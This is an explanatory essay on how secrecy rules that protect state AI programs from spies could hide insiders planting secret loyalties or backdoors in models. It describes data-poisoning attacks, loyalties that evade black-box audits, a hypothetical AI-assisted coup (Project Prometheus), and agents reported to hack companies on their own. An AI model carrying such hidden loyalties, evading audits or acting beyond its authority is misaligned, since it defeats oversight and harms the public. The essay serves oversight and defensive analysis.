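# Secrecy Against Foreign Spies as Cover for Internal Tampering With State AI Models

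## What are need-to-know rules, and what would internal tampering with a state AI model be?

A state AI program is a government-run or government-controlled effort to build, train or adapt advanced AI models. A government that runs one will want to keep foreign spies away from it, usually through need-to-know rules, which let a person with a security clearance see only the information their own task requires. Internal tampering is a hidden change to a model, its training data or its training code, made or ordered by people inside the program, who might want a model that quietly favors them. There is no publicly known case of a state program's own leaders doing this. Need-to-know rules could make such tampering harder to detect, because they leave fewer people able to look at the model and notice a change.

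### How developers make a model

To build a language model, a developer first gathers and filters a very large collection of text and code. In the next stage, pre-training, a training program repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, these numbers, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned about language, chemistry, software and much else. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Thirteen billion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A trillion would take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable hard drive.

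A pre-trained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then have people or other programs score its answers so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. This stage shapes much of how the model behaves, including what it refuses and whose instructions take priority. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to corrupt it. They also think it likely that developers vet this data less strictly than the public text used for pre-training, because they expect attacks to come from outside.

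Testers then evaluate the model by giving it questions and tasks to find out what it can do and where it misbehaves. To deploy the model, the operator copies the weights onto servers, adds standing instructions and monitoring, and gives users access. Instead of doing all of this itself, a government can buy a finished commercial model and only adapt it, which is much less work and takes far fewer people.

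### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

The United States classifies information, from lowest to highest, as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, classification is meant to make it less likely that people or foreign nations will obtain government information without authorization and use it to harm the country.

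A clearance records that the government has investigated someone and found him or her eligible to handle secrets up to a given level. It does not give access to those secrets by itself. Under the US executive order *Access to Classified Information*, an employee must also have a need-to-know, and in practice someone who already holds the information judges whether the employee needs it. According to the IT Law Wiki, the employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for former presidents, some former officials and historical researchers.

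A technician with a Top Secret clearance might maintain the cooling in a government data center. Her job requires temperature readings and a floor plan, so under need-to-know rules she gets only those. If she asks what the machines are training, the right answer is that she has no need to know, even if nobody suspects her of anything.

Compartments restrict access further. A compartment is a body of classified information open only to a named list of people, whatever clearance others hold. To join the list, a person has to be "read in", which means a formal briefing and usually another signature. A special access program is a US classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level alone requires, and the government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist. The technician may never have heard the name of the program a colleague at the next desk is working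 on. Staff work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, leave their phones outside, and use computer networks with no connection to the public internet.

### Secret and still altered

Calling an AI model "secure" can refer to its confidentiality, which means protecting information from people who should not see it, or its integrity, which means protecting the system from secret or unauthorized changes. For Banerjee and Aarne, the typical threat to confidentiality is theft of the model's weights, and the typical threat to integrity is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. They think governments and companies give integrity too little attention.

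A model's confidentiality and integrity can fail independently. If a foreign service bribes an administrator and copies a defense ministry's model, the model is no longer confidential, but the ministry's own copy behaves exactly as before. Suppose instead that no spy gets in, but the head of the program has a trusted engineer secretly add a few hundred examples to the post-training data, and the finished model slants its summaries of internal investigations in the head's favor. The weights are still secret, but the model has been altered without its users' knowledge.

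Banerjee and Aarne also recount a real attack on integrity that, like those invented cases, involved no theft. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text created a weakness that let users get past the model's safety limits. The same report cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). These results show that a little bad data can change a large model, though neither came from a state program, and a crude backdoor falls far short of a model that serves one official.

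The phrase "secret or unauthorized" matters in a state program because its controllers, the officials or managers who direct the work and decide who is given access, are often the same people who authorize changes to the model. A change they order is authorized, at least on paper, but it is still tampering if the users, the auditors and the rest of the government do not know about it. Banerjee and Aarne name foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups as the main possible attackers, and consider foreign states the most likely. They do not list a government's own controllers separately. The closest attacker they describe is the company executive, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure internal reviewers. An official with power over a compartment would seem to have at least as much freedom to do such things,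 though that is an argument by analogy.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rate secret loyalties as the most severe form of tampering in the long run. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state, an AI company executive or another powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This condition excludes some behavior that looks like a secret loyalty from outside. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before it answered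 some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended, and if so, it was not a secret loyalty.

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from loyalties that activate only on a narrow trigger, such as a single password, to those that have the model assess every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one act fixed in advance to whatever act the model itself chooses.

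Tampering can be narrow or broad both in what activates it and in what the model then does, as some invented cases from a ministry show. A model that deletes one official's name from audit summaries whenever a certain code appears is narrow in both. If the code instead makes the model work for that official by any means that suit the occasion, the activation is narrow and the action broad. A model that checks everything it receives for criticism of the official, and always leaves that criticism out of its response, has broad activation and a narrow action. An assistant that is broad in both would take the official's interests into account whenever it drafted, advised or wrote code, and no single output need look odd. So far, only the narrow kind has been tested in an experiment. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained loyalty to a particular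 politician into openly available models, and auditors who saw only inputs and outputs failed to pick those models out under realistic conditions.

A LessWrong post, *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, distinguishes a secret loyalty from an ordinary backdoor by who chooses the behavior. The maker of a standard backdoor chooses both the trigger and the output at training time. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, so the model needs some representation of the principal and the principal's interests, and it has to recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an act. By this test, the model that deletes a name at a code word is an ordinary backdoor that serves somebody, although it still fits on Kwon and colleagues' scales. Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish the two by how capable the model is, and hold that the method of attack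 may be identical.

Nobody knows how hard such a goal is to instill. The LessWrong post argued that it probably takes much more poisoned data than a simple trigger does, because the model has to learn who the principal is and what would help. A commenter objected that a large model already knows this about any well-known organization, so a sentence or two of instruction would be enough. The post's author agreed about the knowledge but maintained that a lasting disposition to pursue someone's interests across new situations is harder to train than a triggered response. That seems right, but only experiments will settle how much harder. The difficulty matters less for the people who run a program, who can write the training set, than for a foreign attacker, who has to get text past the developer's filters.

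Banerjee and Aarne also thought that the models of their time lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for a principal. That judgment soon became dated. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own, as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. Those agents had no known hidden principal, so the episode is relevant to whether models can carry out a covert plan but leaves open whether anyone can direct them to do so.

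A government could also make its model obey a leader openly, for example by publishing a rule that the model puts the president's instructions above a minister's. People might find the rule alarming, but they could argue about it, challenge it in court or vote against whoever wrote it. Kwon and colleagues accept that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, and they call for new technical defenses only against secret ones. Classification makes the two harder to distinguish, because a directive that twenty people in a compartment can read is still secret from everyone else who relies on the model.

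### Government AI programs in late 2026

Military personnel already use commercial frontier models on classified US networks. Banerjee and Aarne report that between August 2022 and August 2023, the number of Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. So far, the government has mostly adapted and used what companies build.

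In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

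In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will coordinate federal efforts and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, but will not be an AI research laboratory. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its founding memorandum describes misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law. Those categories do not include officials who alter the government's own models.

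Money and computing power are also moving toward the state. According to an opinion column in Townhall, developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies, which suggests that it has not already done so.

As of mid-November 2026, the United States has no publicly known single national AGI project, though an unacknowledged program would not show up in the news. Training a frontier model from scratch takes data centers that are hard to hide, but secretly adapting a model the government has already bought would take very few resources.

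A state has good reason to keep its AI models behind clearances, compartments and sealed rooms, because a spy could steal an entire model by copying one file. But to detect tampering, someone would need to see the same things a spy wants, namely the data, the code, the weights and the record of who changed them. Rules that keep these from spies also keep them from most of the program's own cleared staff and from all outside overseers except the few the law entitles to be told. If a model's controllers alter it to serve themselves, the people best placed to notice will mostly be those the controllers chose to let in.

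## Why would a state keep most of its own staff from seeing its AI model?

A foreign intelligence service can bribe, blackmail or trick anyone with access to a secret AI model, and it may need only one such person to steal it. The state cannot undo the theft, because the thief has a working copy and can make more. This is a strong reason to keep even loyal, cleared staff away from the model, and anyone who wants more people to inspect a state AI program has to address this risk.

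### What a thief gains from the weights

Training a frontier model takes an enormous data set, thousands of specialized chips and researchers who know how to make the process work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids these costs. Running the model was already cheap in 2024, at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

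The thief also escapes the owner's control. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy in a foreign data center. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

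A model that a ministry has trained on classified documents may have memorized passages from them, and someone with the weights can try to extract those passages. A rival with a stolen copy could also experiment on it to find inputs that mislead the model, then use them against the original. There is no publicly known case of either happening after the theft of a state's model, but both risks follow from how these models work.

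### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind an operation, then described a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

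| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage of weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Caps on how many people have access, two-person approval of sensitive code |
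| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on phones near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation of stored weights, no one working alone |

SL3 is the first level at which RAND addresses insiders and limits how many people can have access to the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts output, at most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them.

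The restricted connection works because weights are large. RAND's example is a server that accepts any code an authorized researcher uploads but sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND warns that a thief could round each weight to four bits and still have a decent model, or might find part of the model useful on its own. It therefore recommends setting the limit as if the weights took up a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth, copying the model in the example would still take almost three decades.

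At SL4, hardware enforces a limit of this kind on every continuous connection out of the protected area, for example through cables that cannot carry more. SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. One is a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, and only after several people have reviewed and approved each transfer. The other is a tamperproof device that lets people run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. No such device existed when RAND wrote. SL5 also requires armed guards, a second authorized person present whenever anyone touches the system, and a facility that meets the US government's standard for Top Secret compartmented information.

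RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that anyone trying would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary measures could take about five years to develop. RAND also thought that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable states was not feasible. This gives governments a reason to hold the most sensitive models themselves, or at least to supply the guards, vetting and secure buildings.

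Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A few believed that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's caps are therefore a compromise between informed guesses, and nobody has measured how much safer a program with 20 people is than one with 200.

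Much of the work since then has been on standards. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, over 50 participants from AI laboratories, national security, data centers and chip suppliers are helping to write a technical roadmap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for AI data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, is drafting security controls that cover model weights, in a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national push to reach the top level.

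RAND's later study *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic. It finds that an operator could use proven technology to build a very secure center for running a finished model, as long as it accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centers for national security and emergency response. Those limits would be a heavy burden for a company with millions of customers but might barely affect a defense ministry.

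### Ideas that a person can carry out in memory

A researcher can memorize the idea behind a valuable AI model, even though no one could memorize a trillion model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

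Stolen weights give the thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen technique comes with no model to run but can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's scores of its answers. If a rival had learned this method before its inventors published it, it could have made each new generation of its own models more useful. It would still have needed chips, data and good engineers, so a stolen idea is most useful to a state that already has a serious AI program.

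Ideas also leak in ways that a limit on outgoing data cannot stop. Experts at RAND's workshop said even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They considered the most serious threat to be human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planted staff and friendly questions at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with access to all of an organization's code might accidentally reveal one team's secrets to another.

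Because ideas are hard to confine to one place, these researchers make compartments the main defense. They illustrate this with an invented company scientist, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret recipe for cheap training depends on that data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second of five levels, Chen asks through her manager and gets a summary. At the third, the recipe's compartment has a codeword, and the summary reaches her through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because those teams have never exchanged material before. At the fourth, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

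At the fifth level, Chen does not even know who works on the recipe. Two researchers in a separate shielded building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under supervision. A spy who recruited Chen would get the summary but need a separate operation to get the recipe. Chen can do her job with the summary but has no way to check it against the recipe.

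This level of protection can also mean no remote work, restricted travel and living quarters next to the laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide whether its ideas are worth the trouble. Their experts agreed on the basic precautions but argued about the expensive ones. Those with an intelligence background mostly thought soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms would justify their cost.

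### How well did compartments work in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs, used guarded sites, travel limits and housing beside the laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of it in September 1942, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that each person should know everything the job required and nothing else. He expected this to limit what any spy could learn and to keep scientists working on their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity about everyone else's.

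The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. At Oak Ridge, young women spent their shifts at control panels, keeping needles within a set range, and most of them learned what the plant was making only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

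Los Alamos, by contrast, held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that people could not design a bomb without talking to one another, and Groves reluctantly accepted the colloquium. The Army instead restricted the laboratory's contact with the outside, using fences, censored mail and limits on travel.

The two physicists who gave the Soviet Union the most useful information about the bomb's design both worked inside those fences. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came with the British scientific mission. British officials had cleared him despite reports of his politics, and the Americans relied on that clearance. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the weapon. Theodore Hall, an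 American, arrived in early 1944 at 18 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year.

Need-to-know rules could not stop Fuchs or Hall, because both needed to know about implosion to do their jobs. Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, but Hall was a teenager with very little past to investigate. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union roughly a year or two.

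Fuchs's career also suggests that the compartments did some good. Before he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, he worked in New York on the theory behind a uranium enrichment plant, and most of what he passed on there was about enrichment. He could describe the plutonium bomb only after he joined the people designing it. A spy at an Oak Ridge control panel could have revealed much less than Fuchs did.

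Several scientists thought the rules slowed the work. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943 and gave the security policy as a main reason. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, told a Senate committee in 1945 that compartments had kept people from combining what they knew and had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. Groves believed the same rules had sped up the work by keeping people to their tasks. Neither could show how the project would have gone under other rules, and Szilard had quarreled with Groves throughout the war.

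The physicist Richard Feynman described the clearest example of a missed error in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). A colleague from another compartment visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in a way that could have started a chain reaction. Much of it was in solution, and water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount is dangerous than when the uranium is dry. Staff at the plant did not know this because the Army had kept the physics of the bomb from them. To correct the mistake, Feynman had to explain the danger to them, and the plant then changed its procedures.

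Feynman also recalled a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they improved their own methods, worked nights and solved nine problems in three months. The ninefold difference in speed is a poor estimate of how much secrecy usually slows work, because it comes from one man's memory three decades later and the group's methods changed along with its morale.

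Very few elected officials knew about the project, which cost about $2 billion. For more than its first year, the Army paid for it from funds whose purpose Congress did not know. According to Groves, War Department officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, and asked them to get the money through without debate. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, started asking questions in 1943 but agreed to stop when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president. By that summer, Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb's design than any member of Congress.

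Groves wrote that his security was meant to keep the Germans from learning of the work, make the bomb's first use a complete surprise, and, as far as possible, keep the Russians from learning how to build one. The project seems to have achieved the first two aims and clearly failed at the third. But nobody can tell how much of the success was due to compartmentalization. Germany had a weak spy network in the United States and a small bomb program of its own. And a spy who gave up because no single person knew enough would have left no record.

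The list of known failures is also incomplete. Hall's name became public only in the 1990s, when the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read decades earlier. National security interviewees told RAND that the great majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Counting known spies is therefore not a reliable way to measure how well compartments worked in the 1940s or work now. The cases of Fuchs and Hall suggest only that compartments can reduce how much one traitor can take, but offer little protection against a traitor whose job requires the central secret.

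### What letting more people in would cost

A stolen model could do damage sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description in 1945 and still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. A state that steals the weights of a finished model needs only enough computers to run it.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a foreign service steal the weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 2 percent with 20 people, nearly 10 percent with 100, and about 63 percent with 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate, but vetting, supervision and limits on outgoing data would lower it. RAND suggests that better-protected ways of working with the weights would make the number of people matter less.

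Someone who checks the model for tampering may also need unusually broad access. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its user all the weights, and that this breaks the access rules RAND proposes even for SL3. An inspector who also had to see the training data and code would need to enter several compartments and would learn how they fit together, which would make the inspector an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want as few people as possible to have such knowledge, and at their highest level they would bar staff in the most sensitive compartments from belonging to any other.

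The size of this risk depends on where the inspector works. An inspector supervised in a sealed room, without a phone or storage device, could examine the weights but would have no practical way to take them out. The inspector would still remember how the program trains its models, and might pass that on years later.

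## How can rules meant to stop spies hide a change made from inside?

Whether an honest colleague could notice a hidden change depends on the stage at which it was made and which records that colleague is allowed to see.

### Who could notice a change at each stage

The people who collect and filter text for pre-training are best placed to spot something that does not belong in it. They would need to know where each document came from, when it arrived and how it was later processed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording this, along with which model wrote any AI-generated text. In a state program, the list of sources may be more secret than the documents, because it could reveal an intercepted cable or an agent abroad. An engineer may therefore see a batch of files under a code number and have no way to check that they match the paperwork.

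The filters can be secret too, because an attacker who understands a filter can write text that gets past it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filter work among separate teams so no single insider understands all of it. In a footnote, they admit this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole process.

Pre-training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the engineers who keep it running would notice an unexplained restart or a sudden rise in the model's errors. But to find out whether the run used the approved data and code, someone would need the history of changes to the code, the order in which the data went in, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A complete record would include the weights before and after every adjustment, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing it would create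 a major bottleneck. Repeating the run may not settle the question, because training the same model twice can produce different weights. Each checkpoint kept as evidence is also a working model that spies could steal, and caps on access like RAND's would keep most engineers from examining it.

Post-training needs much less data and far fewer people than pre-training. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that post-training staff would be best placed to insert a secret loyalty, because they shape the model's values. He added that he did not know how AI companies are organized internally. If he is right, their immediate colleagues are also best placed to notice. To do so, they would have to read the training examples and the instructions for scoring answers, and compare the training runs that took place with those that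 someone approved. A state may have good reason to restrict access to these records, since the examples could include real intelligence questions and its analysts' answers.

Reading the examples may not be enough to find the poisoned ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI reviewer had exact information about how an attack worked and what behavior it produced, but still failed to filter out the poisoned data. A colleague with full access might also miss it, and secrecy rules that deny colleagues access leave them no chance to find it.

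Testers can see the model's answers, but they also need earlier results and the document that describes how the model should behave to tell an odd answer from an intended one. If part of that document is in a compartment they can't access, they may mistake a real fault for a classified requirement. They would need the weights to look for a cause inside the model, and the rules against theft protect the weights most strictly. Testers who have only the answers have so far done badly at finding narrow secret loyalties under realistic conditions.

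The administrators who copy the model onto servers at deployment could notice that it differs from the one that passed the tests. To do so, they would need a fingerprint of the tested weights (a short code that changes if any weight does) and a record of who approved the release, which tests took place and how the model should behave. They would also need to see the model's standing instructions, which someone could replace without changing the weights.

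After that, only the users are left to notice the change. An analyst might see that a summary omits a certain official's name and not find it suspicious. Analysts in four agencies might suspect a pattern if they knew they had all seen the same omission, but need-to-know rules discourage them from comparing classified summaries. A central log of everyone's conversations with the model could reveal the pattern, but it would be one of the most sensitive files in the government.

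Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals and training data. Ideally they would also get the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. In a program that keeps each stage separate, an auditor would need access to every compartment to see all of this.

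### An invented program with 2,000 cleared staff

Suppose a state AI program employs 2,000 people, all with the same high clearance, and sixty of them work on post-training. The head of the program creates a sub-compartment for some of the post-training data and gives four of the sixty access. The official reason is that the data comes from a human agent abroad, who could die if the information leaked.

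If all 2,000 employees could open the post-training files, any of them could in theory find a change. Most never would, because a guard or an electrician has no reason to open a training set and might not understand it. But an engineer from another team might look out of curiosity, and someone planning a change couldn't predict who would.

Need-to-know rules reduce the number of possible witnesses from 2,000 to 60. This excludes 97 percent of the staff but keeps most of the people who know what normal post-training data looks like. The sub-compartment then reduces the 60 to 4. It excludes only 56 more people, but all of them have the skills to recognize abnormal data.

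Suppose also that each person who handles the data has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a hidden change and reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 95 percent with 60 people and about 19 percent with 4. The 5 percent is made up, and the real figure for the four could well be lower, because the head chose them and can promote or remove them.

One of the other 56 might still suspect something, perhaps because the schedule shows that the last training run took a day longer than her team's data can explain. She asks a colleague in the sub-compartment, who says he cannot discuss it. She then asks the security officer, who says she has no need to know.

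Both of them have followed the rules. They have to refuse if the files contain an agent's reports, and they would refuse in the same words if the files contain a change in the head's favor. Even then, the security officer might sincerely believe the agent exists. Their refusal therefore gives her no evidence about what the files contain. If she keeps asking about a compartment she has not entered, she also risks suspicion, because a spy would do the same.

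The head's most important power here is drawing compartments. An engineer with permission to edit the training data can alter it, but colleagues can read the edit and someone else keeps the log. An administrator who can delete log entries cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy. The head may have neither permission, but by setting the boundary of the sub-compartment, the head decides who can read the data and the log, and which reviewers can examine the result. The head can also redraw the boundary to exclude a reviewer who becomes troublesome.

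In the United States, only a few department heads and their principal deputies can normally create a special access program, so the example assumes a head who is free to subdivide an existing one. A rule requiring someone outside the program to approve each new sub-compartment would remove much of this power, as long as that person could find out what the sub-compartment was for.

### Leaders who can demand exclusive access

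Forethought describes a more extreme hypothetical case called Project Prometheus. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single authority to protect national security, and gives its leader, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. The project builds an AI system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has the AI systems make all their successors secretly loyal to him.

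The new systems go through rigorous security testing, but no outside organization can find their secret loyalty to Reeves, because the project is far ahead of anyone who might check its work. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

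The later steps require AI that surpasses top human experts and an army of machines that can replace soldiers, but the early steps depend much less on technology. The government gives Reeves control of the only frontier project for security reasons, and he then removes the people who might have objected. He does not need to hide what he is doing until the secret loyalty, because replacing researchers with faster AI systems would look like good management.

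Forethought expects access to the most capable AI systems to narrow as they become more dangerous. Companies and governments will not give the public a system that can design weapons, and may not give most of their own employees full use of it. Leaders may escape these limits. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to be more productive or to reduce legal liability, and a head of state or a general could demand it on national security grounds. Forethought thinks employees would find such demands hard to resist. Restricting access for safety also makes it more exclusive for those who keep it.

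In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, partly because doing so required so much technical work. This protection is weaker when few people do the work, such as when a government only adapts a finished model. Compartments weaken it further because fewer people can see each part.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives partly because executives can override the controls that restrain other insiders. The law may not restrain executives much either. An ordinary employee who tampers with a model risks prosecution and lawsuits. But few people have broader legitimate access than the person in charge, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers employees who use such access to alter a model.

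They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Theranos, which sold unreliable blood tests, is the closest of the three to a compartmented program. According to the journalist John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), its founder discouraged teams from talking to each other, and its engineers could not freely consult its chemists. Protecting trade secrets gave the company a respectable reason for this separation.

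Banerjee and Aarne also warn about junior researchers, who can reach the data and weights directly without attracting the attention an executive would. In an ordinary company, an unusual request from a chief executive soon becomes gossip. In a compartment, only the few people who receive the request may hear of it, and they have signed an agreement not to discuss their work outside.

### Do secrecy and integrity conflict in principle?

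In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the nonprofit contractor MITRE, developed a mathematical model of a secure computer system for the US Air Force. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reduces the model to two rules. Every file and running program carries a label, such as Secret or Top Secret. A program's label is written λ(s) and a file's is written λ(o).

- No read up: the program may read the file only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
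- No write down: the program may write to the file only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

A label can include compartments as well as a level. One label is then "≥" another only if its level is at least as high and it includes every compartment on the other. For example, a Top Secret program in compartment A can read a Secret file in compartment A but not one in compartment B.

The first rule keeps a Secret program out of Top Secret files. The second stops a Top Secret program from copying what it has read into a file that less trusted people can open. Bell and LaPadula's model applies the second rule to programs, not the people who run them, on the assumption that cleared people will not leak but their software might contain hidden instructions to do so.

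Sandhu notes that the rules bar an Unclassified program from reading a Secret file but allow it to write to one, so it could damage or destroy data that it cannot see. Some systems therefore let programs write only at their own level. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, explains that nobody can leak a secret without reading it, but anyone who can write to a file can put bad information into it without reading anything. Protecting integrity therefore always requires some trust in the people who can write.

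Kenneth Biba, also of MITRE, proposed rules for integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), another report for the Air Force. His labels, written here as ω, rank how far people can rely on a program or file. In the best-known version of his model, both rules reverse Bell and LaPadula's.

- No read down: the program may read the file only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- No write up: the program may write to the file only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

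Biba's rules would keep unreliable information from flowing into anything more reliable. The software that trains an approved model could not read unvetted data, and a program of doubtful origin could not write to the approved training set.

If a system uses the same label for both purposes, a program can read a file only when the program's label is at least as high as the file's and also no higher, so the two must be equal. The same holds for writing. As Sandhu notes, programs can then read and write only at their own label, and no information passes from one label to another. A Top Secret program can't read even an Unclassified manual, and an inspector can't examine work from several compartments.

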